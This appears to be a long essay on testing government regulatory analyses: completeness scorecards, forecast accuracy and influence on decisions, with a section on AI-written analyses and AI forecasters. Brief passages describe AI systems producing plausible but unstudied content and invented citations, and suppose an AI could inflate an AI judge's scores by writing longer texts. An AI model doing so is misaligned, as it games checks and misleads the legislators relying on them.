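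Analysts show uncertainty by changing their assumptions and recalculating. Schwartz and colleagues ran the refinery model with equipment failures, unexpectedly high demand and other problems. Compliance was in doubt only under very unlikely combinations of these, and only in the summer months. Software can now run thousands of such combinations, but people still have to choose which ones are plausible and how large a risk of error they will accept. Asking an AI system the same question a hundred times is no substitute, because the spread of its answers measures how consistent the system is, not whether it is right.

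Net benefits also count every dollar equally, whoever gets it. If a rule gives each poor household $60 and costs each rich household $100, and there are equal numbers of each, the net loss is $40 per pair. If a dollar to the poor household counts double, there is a net gain of $20. The 2023 circular recommended weights of this kind until Trump revoked it. Data can't determine the right weight, though AI could help break effects down by income or region where the data exist.

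Some laws exist to change how resources are distributed. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the analysis OIRA requires gives little useful guidance on tax and benefit rules. Legislatures pass many tax and benefit bills, so a requirement built around net benefits would be a poor fit for part of their work.

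### Lead in gasoline

The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap the limits on lead. Hahn and Tetlock explain why it changed its mind, drawing on a later account by Albert Nichols, who co-wrote the 1985 analysis. A first analysis in March 1984 put the benefits so far above the costs that EPA quickly organized a more detailed one. The table compares Hahn and Tetlock's summary of the results with the yearly figures in the 1985 analysis, summed over 1985 to 1988 without discounting.

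| Effect, in 1983 dollars | Hahn and Tetlock | Schwartz and colleagues, 1985–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult blood pressure | over $18 billion | $18.7 billion |
| Children's health | almost $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Vehicle maintenance | about $3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Fuel economy | not listed | $0.5 billion |
| Less pollution from misfueling | about $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Refining costs | under $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
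| Net benefits | $4 billion to $20 billion | $3.9 billion without blood pressure, $22.7 billion with it |

About three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure, and without them net benefits shrank to about a sixth of their size. The blood pressure estimate was also the least certain. It assumed that gasoline lead raised blood lead, that blood lead raised blood pressure, and that blood pressure caused heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Most of the value of preventing these depended on the $1 million figure. Both studies supporting the link between blood lead and blood pressure used the same national survey. Goldstein told EPA Journal that the link was "still an unproven contention", partly because studies of workers with much more lead in their blood had not generally found more heart attacks and strokes. When EPA announced the rule, it asked the public for more evidence on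 the question.

The estimate could also have been too low. It covered only men aged 40 to 59, and only white men for heart attacks, strokes and deaths, because data on other groups were more limited. *Our impact* (2011), from the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, lists high blood pressure in adults among the known harms of lead.

The strictest limit EPA compared had the highest net benefits whether or not analysts counted the blood pressure benefits, and whatever they assumed about misfueling, so EPA could choose a limit without settling the matter. Savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the refining costs, so even someone who put no value on children's health should have favored the rule. The total was uncertain by a factor of about six, but the ranking of the options didn't change. A legislator who receives a large and doubtful total, from people or from an AI system, should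 therefore ask whether any plausible change in the assumptions would put a different option first.

The final rule of March 1985 was stricter than the one EPA had proposed the previous August. It kept the limit of 0.1 grams from January 1986 and added an interim limit of 0.5 grams from July 1985. It was also cheaper because refineries, which could already trade lead rights, could now "bank" early reductions for use in 1986 and 1987. Hahn and Tetlock put the saving at $200 million. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the proposed rule would have cost $1,014 million in present value over three years, while the final rule with banking would cost between $879 million and $932 million and remove more lead.

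But banking barely changed net benefits. It let refiners use more lead in the later years, when cuts were worth slightly more, so benefits fell by a little more than costs. Schwartz and colleagues dismissed the difference as noise and recommended banking mainly because it would help refineries cope with unexpected problems.

People close to the decision credited the analysis. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review at OMB, recalled that "a very fine piece of analysis persuaded everyone" that the harm was greater than they had thought. Nichols, writing in EPA Journal, was more cautious, saying that many other factors had mattered but that the size of the estimated health gains had helped speed up the process. EPA's review of 15 of its own analyses found that the lead case produced the largest gain in net benefits, $6.7 billion, while all 15 together had cost about $10 million to prepare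 (EPA 2018).

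## Checking whether an analysis is complete

Few analyses are as complete as the one on lead in gasoline. Researchers know this from content tests, which they often run as scorecards.

### Scorecards in the United States

The simplest scorecard is a list of yes-or-no questions. Robert Hahn and colleagues scored 48 analyses that American agencies prepared between 1996 and 1999. Harrington and Morgenstern report that 90 percent of these analyses put a dollar value on costs, but only half did so for benefits and 29 percent calculated net benefits. Two-thirds discussed alternatives, and a quarter calculated what the alternatives would cost and achieve. Only half had an executive summary.

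In 2007 Hahn and Dudley published the results of applying a 76-item checklist to 74 analyses of environmental rules from three administrations. According to Hahn and Tetlock, 69 percent of these analyses gave no quantitative information on net benefits. The average number of checklist items in an analysis hardly changed despite years of practice and White House review, going from 30.0 before the end of 1990 to 30.5 afterward. More of the later analyses calculated net benefits, but fewer considered alternatives.

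The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, created the Regulatory Report Card to grade how well agencies did each part. It has 12 criteria in three groups: openness, analysis and use. *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* (Dooling and Hickman, 2025) describes the scoring. To grade an agency's account of the problem, for example, scorers check whether it identifies a market failure or other systemic problem, offers a testable theory of the cause and supports that theory with evidence. Scorers give each criterion from 0 points, for little or no relevant content, to 5, for a complete analysis with at least one best practice, for a maximum total of 60.

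*Regulatory Analysis and Regulatory Reform* (Ellig and Abdukadirov 2015) reports scores for the analyses of 108 major rules proposed from 2008 to 2012. The average was 31.2 points, and the best analysis, for a 2009 fuel economy rule, got 48. Agencies did best at making their documents easy to find (3.7 out of 5) and worst at setting goals by which anyone could later judge the rule (1.3). The scorers found little sign that agencies had used the analyses in their decisions.

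Ellig and Abdukadirov call 31.2 out of 60 an F, which is harsher than the descriptions in their own scale. The score averages 2.6 per criterion, and the scale describes a 2 as "some relevant discussion" and a 3 as reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects. The project's first paper, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, found average quality "somewhat better" than earlier scorecards showed. This may be partly because a graded scale gives credit for partial answers.

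### Scorecards and official reviews in Europe

Andrea Renda scored all 70 impact assessments that the European Commission had completed on major proposals by June 2005. Hahn and Tetlock compared his results with Hahn and Dudley's.

| Element | US analyses (74) | EU assessments (70) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
| Range for total costs | 34% | 13% |
| Best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
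| Range for total benefits | 26% | 3% |
| Best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| Range for net benefits | 20% | 4% |

The two studies used different scorers, standards and periods, so small differences between their results mean little, but the gap on costs is too wide to dismiss. The European requirement was also only about two years old. Almost every item on Renda's scorecard became less common between 2003 and 2005, so assessments were not yet improving with experience.

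The *RSB Annual Report 2023* shows that the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave 42 percent of first drafts a negative opinion that year, 46 percent a positive opinion with reservations, and only 12 percent a positive opinion without reservations. The share of negative opinions had risen, yet the average score across the board's 13 quality components was marginally higher than in the previous three years, since an average can hide a serious failure in one component. The drafts were strongest on clarity and on the case for acting at EU level, and weakest on the choice of options, which officials had sometimes designed to support an option they already preferred.

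Bruegel's *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026) adds that only about 40 percent of assessments estimate costs fully, and even fewer quantify benefits. That seems better than what Renda found, though the measures differ.

These figures describe only the assessments that officials wrote, so a government can raise its average score by skipping those that would have been hardest to write. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) counts 48 proposals for ordinary legislation in 2025 that came from the Commission's published work program, where an assessment is the general rule. Only 23 had one, and for another 23 the Commission supplied a staff paper justifying the proposal instead. In 2024 the board saw three assessments, too few to report any trend.

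Two other OECD members publish similar figures. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. The committee rated 70 percent fit for purpose when departments first submitted them and 95 percent after review. It failed one in seven of the transport department's first submissions and 60 percent of the housing ministry's. In Sweden, Regelrådet's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) reports that 41 percent of assessments were acceptable, down from around 60 percent in recent years. The Swedish council issued a record 252 opinions that year. The fall in acceptable assessments could come from worse documents, harder cases or stricter reviewers.

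The British improvement from 70 to 95 percent may also mean that departments thought harder about their proposals when answering the committee's objections, or only that they learned which paragraphs the committee wants to see.

### Objections to scorecards

A checklist records whether an analysis contains a figure for net benefits, but not whether the figure is any good. Hahn and his colleagues accept this, and argue that the items are necessary for a good analysis but not sufficient. The Report Card's scorers go further and judge how well the agency did each part, but they don't redo the calculations.

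Scorecards also give equal weight to analyses, and to items within them, that differ in importance. Harrington and Morgenstern point out that Hahn's team weighted every analysis equally, although the EPA generally spends more on analyzing rules with larger effects. If the few rules that account for most of the costs and benefits have good analyses, the average score understates how well informed the largest decisions are. On the Report Card, how easy an analysis is to find online counts as much as its assessment of costs and benefits.

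Hahn and Tetlock say the EPA often left out figures it could easily have produced, though they agree that the science available to supply figures varies widely between rules. Of 60 analyses that put some costs into money and considered an alternative, 11 gave no costs for the alternatives, even though the agency had already built the cost models. Two others, on farm pesticides and on waste from wood preservatives, estimated the number of lives saved but put no money value on any benefit, when the agency could have multiplied the lives by the value of a statistical life.

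In 2003 the law professor Richard Parker, in *Grading the Government*, attacked as unsound three influential scorecards of a different kind, whose compilers had tallied the costs and benefits of the rules themselves. They had concluded, for instance, that more than half of major rules since 1981 failed a cost-benefit test. Parker objected that they used undisclosed data, made calculations nobody could repeat, presented forecasts as measurements and left out every benefit that had not been quantified. Hahn (2004) responded to the critics in *The Economic Analysis of Regulation*. Parker (2006), in *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement*, reports that the defenders mostly did not deny these practices, but argued that they were justified on policy grounds or made no material difference, or that no alternative existed. Parker was their opponent, so his summary may be unfair to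 them.

Most of Parker's objections don't apply to a completeness checklist, because someone can record whether an analysis states its net benefits without believing the number. His complaint about unquantified benefits still applies in a weaker form, because an agency loses marks for refusing to put a monetary value on something it can't measure, even when refusing is the honest course.

The argument only partly followed political lines. Mercatus describes itself as a source of "market-oriented ideas", and Hahn was a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, promoted Parker's report. But William Niskanen, who chaired the libertarian Cato Institute, used *More Lonely Numbers* to criticize a proposal by Hahn and a co-author that agencies fill in a standard scorecard for each major rule.

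The Report Card's creators say in *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, that they trained their scorers and audited the scores to prevent bias. Dooling and Hickman argue that because the criteria come from the president's order and OMB's guidance, a score at least measures whether agencies follow their instructions. Bias probably matters little when a scorer looks for a net benefits figure, and more when someone decides that the average score deserves an F. Official reviewers in Europe, who don't work for think tanks, have also found large gaps, although a review body has its own interest in finding faults to correct.

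### Complete documents written by AI

A high score has been some evidence of care because a complete analysis used to take work. On the Report Card, rules the Bush administration rushed out between the 2008 election and the inauguration scored 23 percent below ordinary rules proposed that year. Harrington and Morgenstern interpret EPA case studies as showing that bigger budgets generally led to better analyses. AI weakens the link between completeness and care, since a language model can write a fluent section on alternatives even if no one has studied them.

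A made-up example shows how AI could make a content test less informative. Suppose half of all analyses are careful, and that 90 percent of the careful ones pass the test but only 30 percent of the careless ones do. An analysis that passes then has a 75 percent chance of being careful. If AI raises the pass rate for careless analyses to 85 percent and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent a legislator could have assumed without the test.

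Some of the extra completeness would be real. An AI system with access to the EPA's cost models could have estimated the costs of the missing alternatives in those 11 analyses, and it would not have left out the step of multiplying lives saved by a dollar value per life. Omissions would also become harder to excuse. But a reader with only a checklist can't tell whether a gap was filled with actual analysis or with plausible text from a model.

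The nearest thing to a test of this comes from Romania, where bills carry an official memorandum explaining the reasons for them. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six language models structured descriptions of 15 legislative changes and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Each model wrote five memoranda per bill, 450 in all. Another AI model then scored these against the real memoranda from 1 to 5 on how many of the official arguments they covered, how well their facts agreed and how similar they were overall.

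| Model | Arguments covered | Facts | Overall closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.64 | 4.40 | 4.63 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.37 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.45 | 4.09 | 4.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.03 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

All six models scored higher on arguments than on facts, as one would expect if completeness is easier to produce than accuracy. The gap was widest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which raised the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap" because a well-organized memorandum gives busy staff less reason to check it, but they did not test this on any staff. The gaps are also small, at most 0.36 of a point, and the judge may have marked facts more strictly than arguments.

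The models did best on bills that followed a familiar template, such as those implementing EU directives, which averaged 4.53 for closeness. They did worst on bills with a particular political history, such as a proposal to set aside money for one religious institution, which averaged 3.93. For these bills, the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual ones. Either kind of reason would pass a checklist that only requires an analysis to state the problem.

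The study is only indirect evidence about impact analysis. A memorandum justifies a bill and doesn't have to forecast its effects, and a text could closely match the official reasons even if those reasons were poor. The models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the smallest in its family, and the three Llama models were older still. Stronger models probably invent fewer article numbers, which would narrow the gap between completeness and accuracy on facts that can be looked up, but the gap might not narrow for forecasts.

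The AI judge had weaknesses that matter to any legislature considering automating its content tests. It never gave a score below 3, even to the smallest model, and it gave Llama 3.3 70B a 4 for arguments in 97 percent of cases. Longer texts also tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.56 between length and closeness. The longer texts may have been better, but if length itself raised the scores, an AI system could score higher by writing more.

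Nobody seems to have published Report Card scores for AI-written impact analyses. Such a study would be fairly cheap, because the criteria are public and the results could be compared with the scores that human scorers have already given the agencies' own analyses of 170 proposed rules.

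## Checking whether its forecasts came true

A complete analysis can still rest on a wrong forecast, and outcome tests check for that error. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) is the best-known such test of American rules.

### Forecasts of cost

Harrington and colleagues looked for environmental and workplace safety rules that had both a cost forecast from the agency and a fairly detailed later estimate, usually by an independent researcher. After consulting more than 50 experts, they found 25 such rules, of which 18 were federal, four Californian and three foreign. They called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within 25 percent of it, or within the agency's own range.

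| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The paper's abstract lists six underestimates of total cost, but its results table shows six underestimates of cost per unit. The version that Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) published under the same title covers 28 rules, of which 14 had their total cost overestimated and three had it underestimated.

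EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, overestimated the cost of removing each unit of pollution about as often as they underestimated it. A rule's total cost is that unit cost multiplied by the amount of pollution removed, and many of the agencies' total estimates were too high because the rules removed less than forecast. It doesn't follow from those high totals that regulation usually turns out cheaper than agencies expect.

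Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total, and half of them ignore the rule. Spending falls to $10 million, which makes the forecast look twice as high as it should have been, but the public also gets only half the benefit. Something like this happened with OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, where industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because compliance was incomplete.

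Other rules did cost less than forecast for those who had to comply. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers, which take sulfur dioxide out of power plant smoke, would remove 80 to 85 percent of it, but they removed about 95 percent. When regulators set a limit for the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took steps to avoid this and lost three. Agencies also overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits, which let firms look for the cheapest way to comply.

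Agencies' working habits also push cost estimates up. Analysts sometimes estimate a rule's maximum cost instead of its most likely cost. Agencies often soften a rule days before publishing it, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that many agencies never update the estimate to match, though the researchers know of no formal study of this. Industry complains when an estimate is too low, and nobody has as strong a reason to complain when it is too high.

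Forecasters can also expect too much of innovation. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports that EPA failed to allow for delays in developing advanced biofuels when it analyzed its renewable fuels rule. In 2013 and 2014, the price of biofuel credits, an upper bound on the cost of complying, exceeded EPA's estimate by as much as 1,400 percent. Speculation probably explains part of the gap.

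Agencies seem to have got better at forecasting quantities. They overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove for four of the five federal rules from before 1981, but for only five of the 13 later ones. Their estimates of cost per unit did not clearly improve.

### Forecasts of benefits

OMB compared benefits as well as costs in its *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*. The report covered 47 rules that five agencies had issued between 1975 and 1996, and used the same 25 percent band.

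| Forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Ratio of benefits to costs | 11 | 22 | 14 | 0 |

When a forecast benefit-cost ratio was too high, the rule delivered less benefit for its cost than the agency had predicted. If only the benefits or only the costs had been checked, OMB assumed the unchecked forecast was accurate. Among the 32 rules for which both had been checked, the ratio was too high for 15 and too low for nine.

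The benefit forecasts look more accurate in this table than they should, because 13 of the 47 rules banned or restricted a pesticide and OMB measured their benefit as the drop in the pesticide's use, which a ban achieves by definition. Of the 26 benefit forecasts that had been checked for the other rules, 18 were too high, six were accurate and two were too low.

Some errors were very large. Later studies found no benefit from OSHA's rules on logging, scaffolds and electric power generation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) forecast eight times the actual benefit of the third brake light on cars and half its actual cost, so its forecast benefit-cost ratio was 16 times the actual one. The brake light was still very cost-effective, so the error did not change which decision was right, as was also the case with leaded gasoline.

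Researchers have criticized OMB's sample. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (Harrington 2006) judged the comparison only slightly less problematic than another study that it called "deeply problematic". *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton 2021) points out that one unpublished study supplied 13 of the 18 EPA rules and that only five of the 18 had large economic effects. *Regulatory policy* (Lutter 2015) applied a stricter standard, looking for rules with later estimates of both costs and something close to people's welfare, such as harm to health. It found five, all from NHTSA.

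Newer studies weakly support the same pattern. Morgenstern summarizes nine case studies in which agencies overestimated costs in ten comparisons and underestimated them in two. They overestimated benefits or effectiveness in ten comparisons, underestimated them in six and were accurate in six. But nine of the ten cost overestimates come from two of the studies. One covered five appliance standards and the other covered a single water loan program in four states, and each standard and each state counts as a separate comparison.

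### The baseline that nobody observes

The missing baseline makes all these later estimates uncertain too. OSHA's ergonomics rule is an unusually clear example. OSHA issued it in November 2000 to reduce strains and similar injuries, and forecast that ten years of compliance would cut them from about 647,000 to 517,000 a year. Congress and the president repealed the rule in March 2001, before it took effect, but by 2003 the number had still fallen to about 435,000. If the rule had survived, anyone who only compared injuries before and after would have credited it with the whole drop.

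The figures suggest that OSHA's baseline was wrong, since the agency did not foresee how far injuries would fall without the rule. They don't show whether the rule would have reduced injuries further, so OMB went too far in thinking they strongly suggested that the rule would have been counterproductive.

Researchers try to estimate the missing baseline from people, firms or places that a rule did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, the Food and Drug Administration required egg farmers to take precautions against a type of salmonella that occurs almost only in eggs. One of Morgenstern's case studies compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs and respond to the same risk factors. Suppose illnesses from the egg type fell by 20 percent after the rule and illnesses from the other types fell by 15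 percent. Researchers would then attribute only the extra 5 percentage points to the rule. The actual study could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

The method fails if the rule affects the comparison group indirectly. When a regulated factory raises its prices, an unregulated competitor may produce more and pollute more, which makes the rule appear more effective than it was. A national law that covers everyone at once may leave no comparison group. Lutter considers the lack of such groups an important reason EPA rarely does these studies. Legislatures would often have the same problem with their own bills.

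Without a comparison group, researchers have to rely on a model or reuse the agency's original baseline. The appliance study reused the baseline, so it credited the standards with every improvement beyond the forecast, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway.

### Averages can suggest a bias that isn't there

Simpson (2011) explains in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* why it would be premature for legislators to mark down official cost estimates automatically, even though most studies find more overestimates than underestimates.

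Averaging the ratios of estimated to actual cost can make an unbiased forecaster seem to overestimate. Suppose a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal chances, and the forecaster predicts $100 million. The estimate is twice the actual cost in the first case and two-thirds of it in the second, so the average ratio is 1.33, an apparent overestimate of a third. Errors of equal proportion have a similar effect. If one estimate is twice the actual cost and another is half of it, the average ratio is 1.25.

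Counting overestimates can also mislead, because costs are often skewed, with many rules costing a little less than average and a few costing far more. Simpson considers a case in which the number of affected plants and the cost per plant are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. The total cost then falls below its mean about 60 percent of the time, so a forecaster who always predicted the correct mean would overestimate that often.

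Simpson proposed regressing later estimates on forecasts instead. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Earlier studies had covered dozens of rules, but he could find comparable total-cost figures for only 18, most of them from outside the United States. The slope was 0.95 and the intercept was close to zero, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. The published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that the data are too limited and noisy to make this a strong argument that the forecasts were unbiased.

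Individual forecasts in the sample ranged from about a fifth of the later figure to 11 times that figure. It is little help to a legislature that errors cancel out over many rules, because it votes on one bill at a time.

### Why so few rules are checked

OMB reviewed 1,119 major rules between 1981 and 2004. It found only 47 rules with both forecasts and later estimates, and some of those were older or minor.

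Agencies have had no general duty to check their forecasts and little reason to do so voluntarily. As Simpson observes, the best result an agency can hope for is to learn that it did its job competently. Outside researchers need data from before the rule, which often weren't collected because nobody was planning a study. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies plan the later study when they adopt the rule.

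Researchers therefore study the rules that happen to have data. Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules, and only a few of the studies provided evidence on a rule's total cost. They note that rules for power plants dominate the field because government agencies collect detailed data on individual boilers. Economists are also particularly interested in market-based rules, which made up eight of Harrington and colleagues' 25 cases but only a tiny fraction of regulation. Agencies overestimated costs for nearly all of those eight, so a more typical sample might contain fewer overestimates.

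In the project that Morgenstern describes, Resources for the Future tried to avoid this problem by studying entire classes of rules, such as all standards of one kind for toxic air pollution. The data turned out to be inadequate, and the organizers chose most of their cases from researchers' proposals.

Rejected proposals are missing from the record. Imagine ten bills that would each produce zero net benefits. Forecasters overestimate five by $50 million and underestimate five by the same amount, so their errors average zero. A legislature that passes every bill with positive forecast net benefits will pass the five overestimates, and each will deliver $50 million less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in public works, where planners choose components partly because they look cheap. Economists call this the "winner's curse". An AI system that drafted and scored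 hundreds of versions of a bill could make it worse, because error would probably account for part of the top-scoring version's lead.

### Projects, environmental statements and budgets

Forecasts for public works, by contrast, tend to underestimate costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail transit in eight American cities, where local officials greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) found cost overruns and benefit shortfalls in a data set of about 2,000 public projects.

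Some of these errors are deliberate, but incentives also affect which errors anyone corrects. An agency and its contractors usually want a project to go ahead, while a regulated industry will publicly dispute a cost estimate that is too low. A correction factor taken from bridges and railways could therefore make forecasts of regulatory costs worse. A single bill may need both kinds of forecast, for instance if it funds water treatment plants and limits what factories discharge.

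In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking*, Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987) audited the forecasts in 29 environmental impact statements. Few were clearly wrong, but many were too vague to test properly. For example, a forecast of some increase in local traffic is compatible with almost any outcome.

CBO's scores of individual bills are harder to check than its projections of the whole budget, which give an amount for each year. Most bills change programs that already exist, and the accounts usually show only total spending. CBO's forecast for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, could be tested because the law created new insurance exchanges. In March 2010, CBO projected that about 21 million people would have coverage through the exchanges in 2016, and the actual number was roughly half that. The projection depended on how millions of people and their employers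 would respond to new choices.

### Testing AI forecasters

Most tests of AI forecasters ask for the probability of an event that will or won't happen within weeks or months. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score also measures how well the forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones:

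Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that five of ten new programs exceed their budgets. Forecaster A gives each program a 50 percent chance of doing so. Forecaster B gives five programs an 80 percent chance, and four of those exceed their budgets. B gives the other five a 20 percent chance, and one of those does. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide which programs to watch. A's squared errors average 0.25. B has eight squared errors of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which average 0.16.

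ForecastBench continually tests how well language models and people forecast future events. In its first results, in 2024, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, beat the best model. By October 2025 the best model scored about 0.10 and the superforecasters about 0.08 (lower is better), and the trend suggested that models would match them around the end of 2026. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best may already have caught up.

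Predicting the results of experiments is closer to what a legislature needs. An experiment has a control group, so the forecaster must predict what difference a treatment makes and not just what will happen. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate people's responses in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The model did about as well on experiments that were still unpublished when its training ended, so its accuracy can't be due only to published results in its training data.

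That is impressive for a model several generations old. But a correlation does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicted twice the true effect every time would still get a perfect 1, and a cost-benefit analysis that doubled every benefit could easily recommend the wrong bill. The experiments also mostly measured how people answered questions soon after reading something, which is very different from how a factory responds to a new law.

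### What these tests leave out

A forecaster who scores well on predicting events may not be able to predict the effects of policies. An AI system that predicted in 2000 that workplace strains would fall to about 435,000 by 2003 would have earned an excellent Brier score, but it could still have been wrong about the effect of OSHA's ergonomics rule. Scoring a forecast of the rule's effect requires an estimate of that effect, and a poor estimate could give a good forecaster a bad score.

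Forecasts are also hard to check when they cover long periods. OSHA's covered ten years, and many bills have effects that last for decades. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast made in late 2026 until late 2036, and by then its users will probably have replaced the system that made it. Skill at forecasting a few months ahead may carry over to forecasting ten years or more ahead, but language models haven't been forecasting long enough for anyone to know.

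People also change their behavior in response to a policy, and human analysts have often mispredicted how. Fraas and colleagues report that for nearly 70 percent of the rules they reviewed, firms complied in substantially different ways than EPA had expected. An AI system that had read the engineering literature might anticipate more of these ways of complying, but questions about elections or share prices don't test whether it can.

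A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Harrington and colleagues explain how an industry's high cost estimates may delay a rule and give firms time to find cheaper ways to comply. The estimates then look far too high, although they might have been nearly right if the rule had taken effect at once.

Testing AI on old rules would avoid the long wait, because researchers already have estimates of what those rules did. But a model trained on OMB's 2005 report may just repeat its finding that the third brake light cost twice what NHTSA forecast. Instructing the model not to use such information is a weak safeguard, since it is hard to verify that the instruction worked. A fair test needs rules whose effects became known only after the model's training ended, and a model that cannot look up the results. Such rules are scarce because governments seldom measure what their rules have done.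 A legislature could create its own test cases by recording each AI forecast before the vote and measuring the outcome later.

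## Finding out whether analysis improved decisions

An official can receive a complete and accurate forecast and then ignore it. Researchers use function tests to look for an effect on the decision, but nobody sees the rule the agency would have written without the analysis. They can compare a proposal with the final rule, but officials who expect a review may drop their worst ideas before they publish anything. Hahn and Tetlock think this deterrent effect could be the most important function of economic analysis, though most statistical studies would miss it.

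Suppose an agency considers ten rules, three of which would cost far more than they are worth. Its economists point this out, so the agency drops those three, then proposes the other seven and adopts them unchanged. A researcher who compares the proposals with the final rules will find no improvement, although the analysis stopped three bad rules. But if industry opposition would have stopped the three rules anyway, an economist who remembers warning against them will give the analysis too much credit.

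Politics makes the problem worse. Shapiro (2006), in *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis*, points out that if the president wants a rule and the analysis supports it, its adoption doesn't show which of them mattered. Cases where the two conflict are more informative but can be hard to find, because when the president blocks a rule that the analysis supported, usually the only evidence is that no rule appeared. Rules that the president wanted despite a poor analysis are much easier to find, and Shapiro gives homeland security rules with very high costs and ill-defined benefits as examples. He concludes that politics generally prevails over analysis when they conflict. He may be right, but the cases researchers can see are mostly ones where the president went ahead despite the analysis.

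### Statistical studies of American rules

Scott Farrow, in *Improving Regulatory Performance* (2000), studied 69 health and safety rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rejected rules would have cost only slightly more per life saved than the adopted ones, and the final rules were no more cost-effective than the proposals. Economists had hoped that White House review would reject rules that cost much more per life saved and make the others more cost-effective before adoption.

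OMB had rejected only seven of the 69 rules, so one unusual case could have changed the comparison. Many of the rules also dated from the early 1980s, when the review process was new. Harrington and Morgenstern add that Farrow could not measure how the prospect of review affected the proposals, and they consider the study inconclusive.

Hahn and Tetlock examined the rules agencies were still adopting after two decades of required analysis. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial benefits and costs expressed in dollars, 14 probably cost more than they were worth. The cost of saving a life ranged from $100,000 for a rule on childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for a rule on solid waste, and the spread had widened since 1986. If analysis had led agencies to favor spending on the rules that save the most lives, the spread should have narrowed. Hahn and Tetlock found "little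 compelling evidence" of a large overall effect, but they could not rule one out.

They still favored more analysis, partly because it is cheap. They estimated that analyzing and reviewing 100 major rules cost about $72 million a year, while blocking just the 14 bad rules would have gained more than $250 million a year. Analysis could therefore pay for itself by stopping a few bad rules, but it didn't stop any of these 14.

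The Mercatus Center's scorers looked in the documents for signs that agencies had used their analyses. Ellig and Abdukadirov report that for 60 percent of the 108 rules on the Report Card, the agency gave no significant evidence that any part of the analysis had informed its decisions. They acknowledge that agencies may use analyses without saying so. Scorers are at least as likely to make the opposite error and credit an analysis that had no influence, since an agency can easily write that it considered the analysis.

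In *The triumph of regulatory politics*, Shapiro and Morrall (2012) examined 109 major rules issued between 2000 and 2009 and found no relationship between the amount of information in a rule's analysis and the rule's net benefits. The result disappointed them, because both had worked at OIRA and supported benefit-cost analysis.

Politically prominent rules tended to have lower net benefits, according to a study summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2012). The study counted a rule as prominent if it drew more public comments than the median rule or if the agency issued it in an administration's last six months. Net benefits were below the median for 30 of the 44 prominent rules and above it for 17 of the 25 others.

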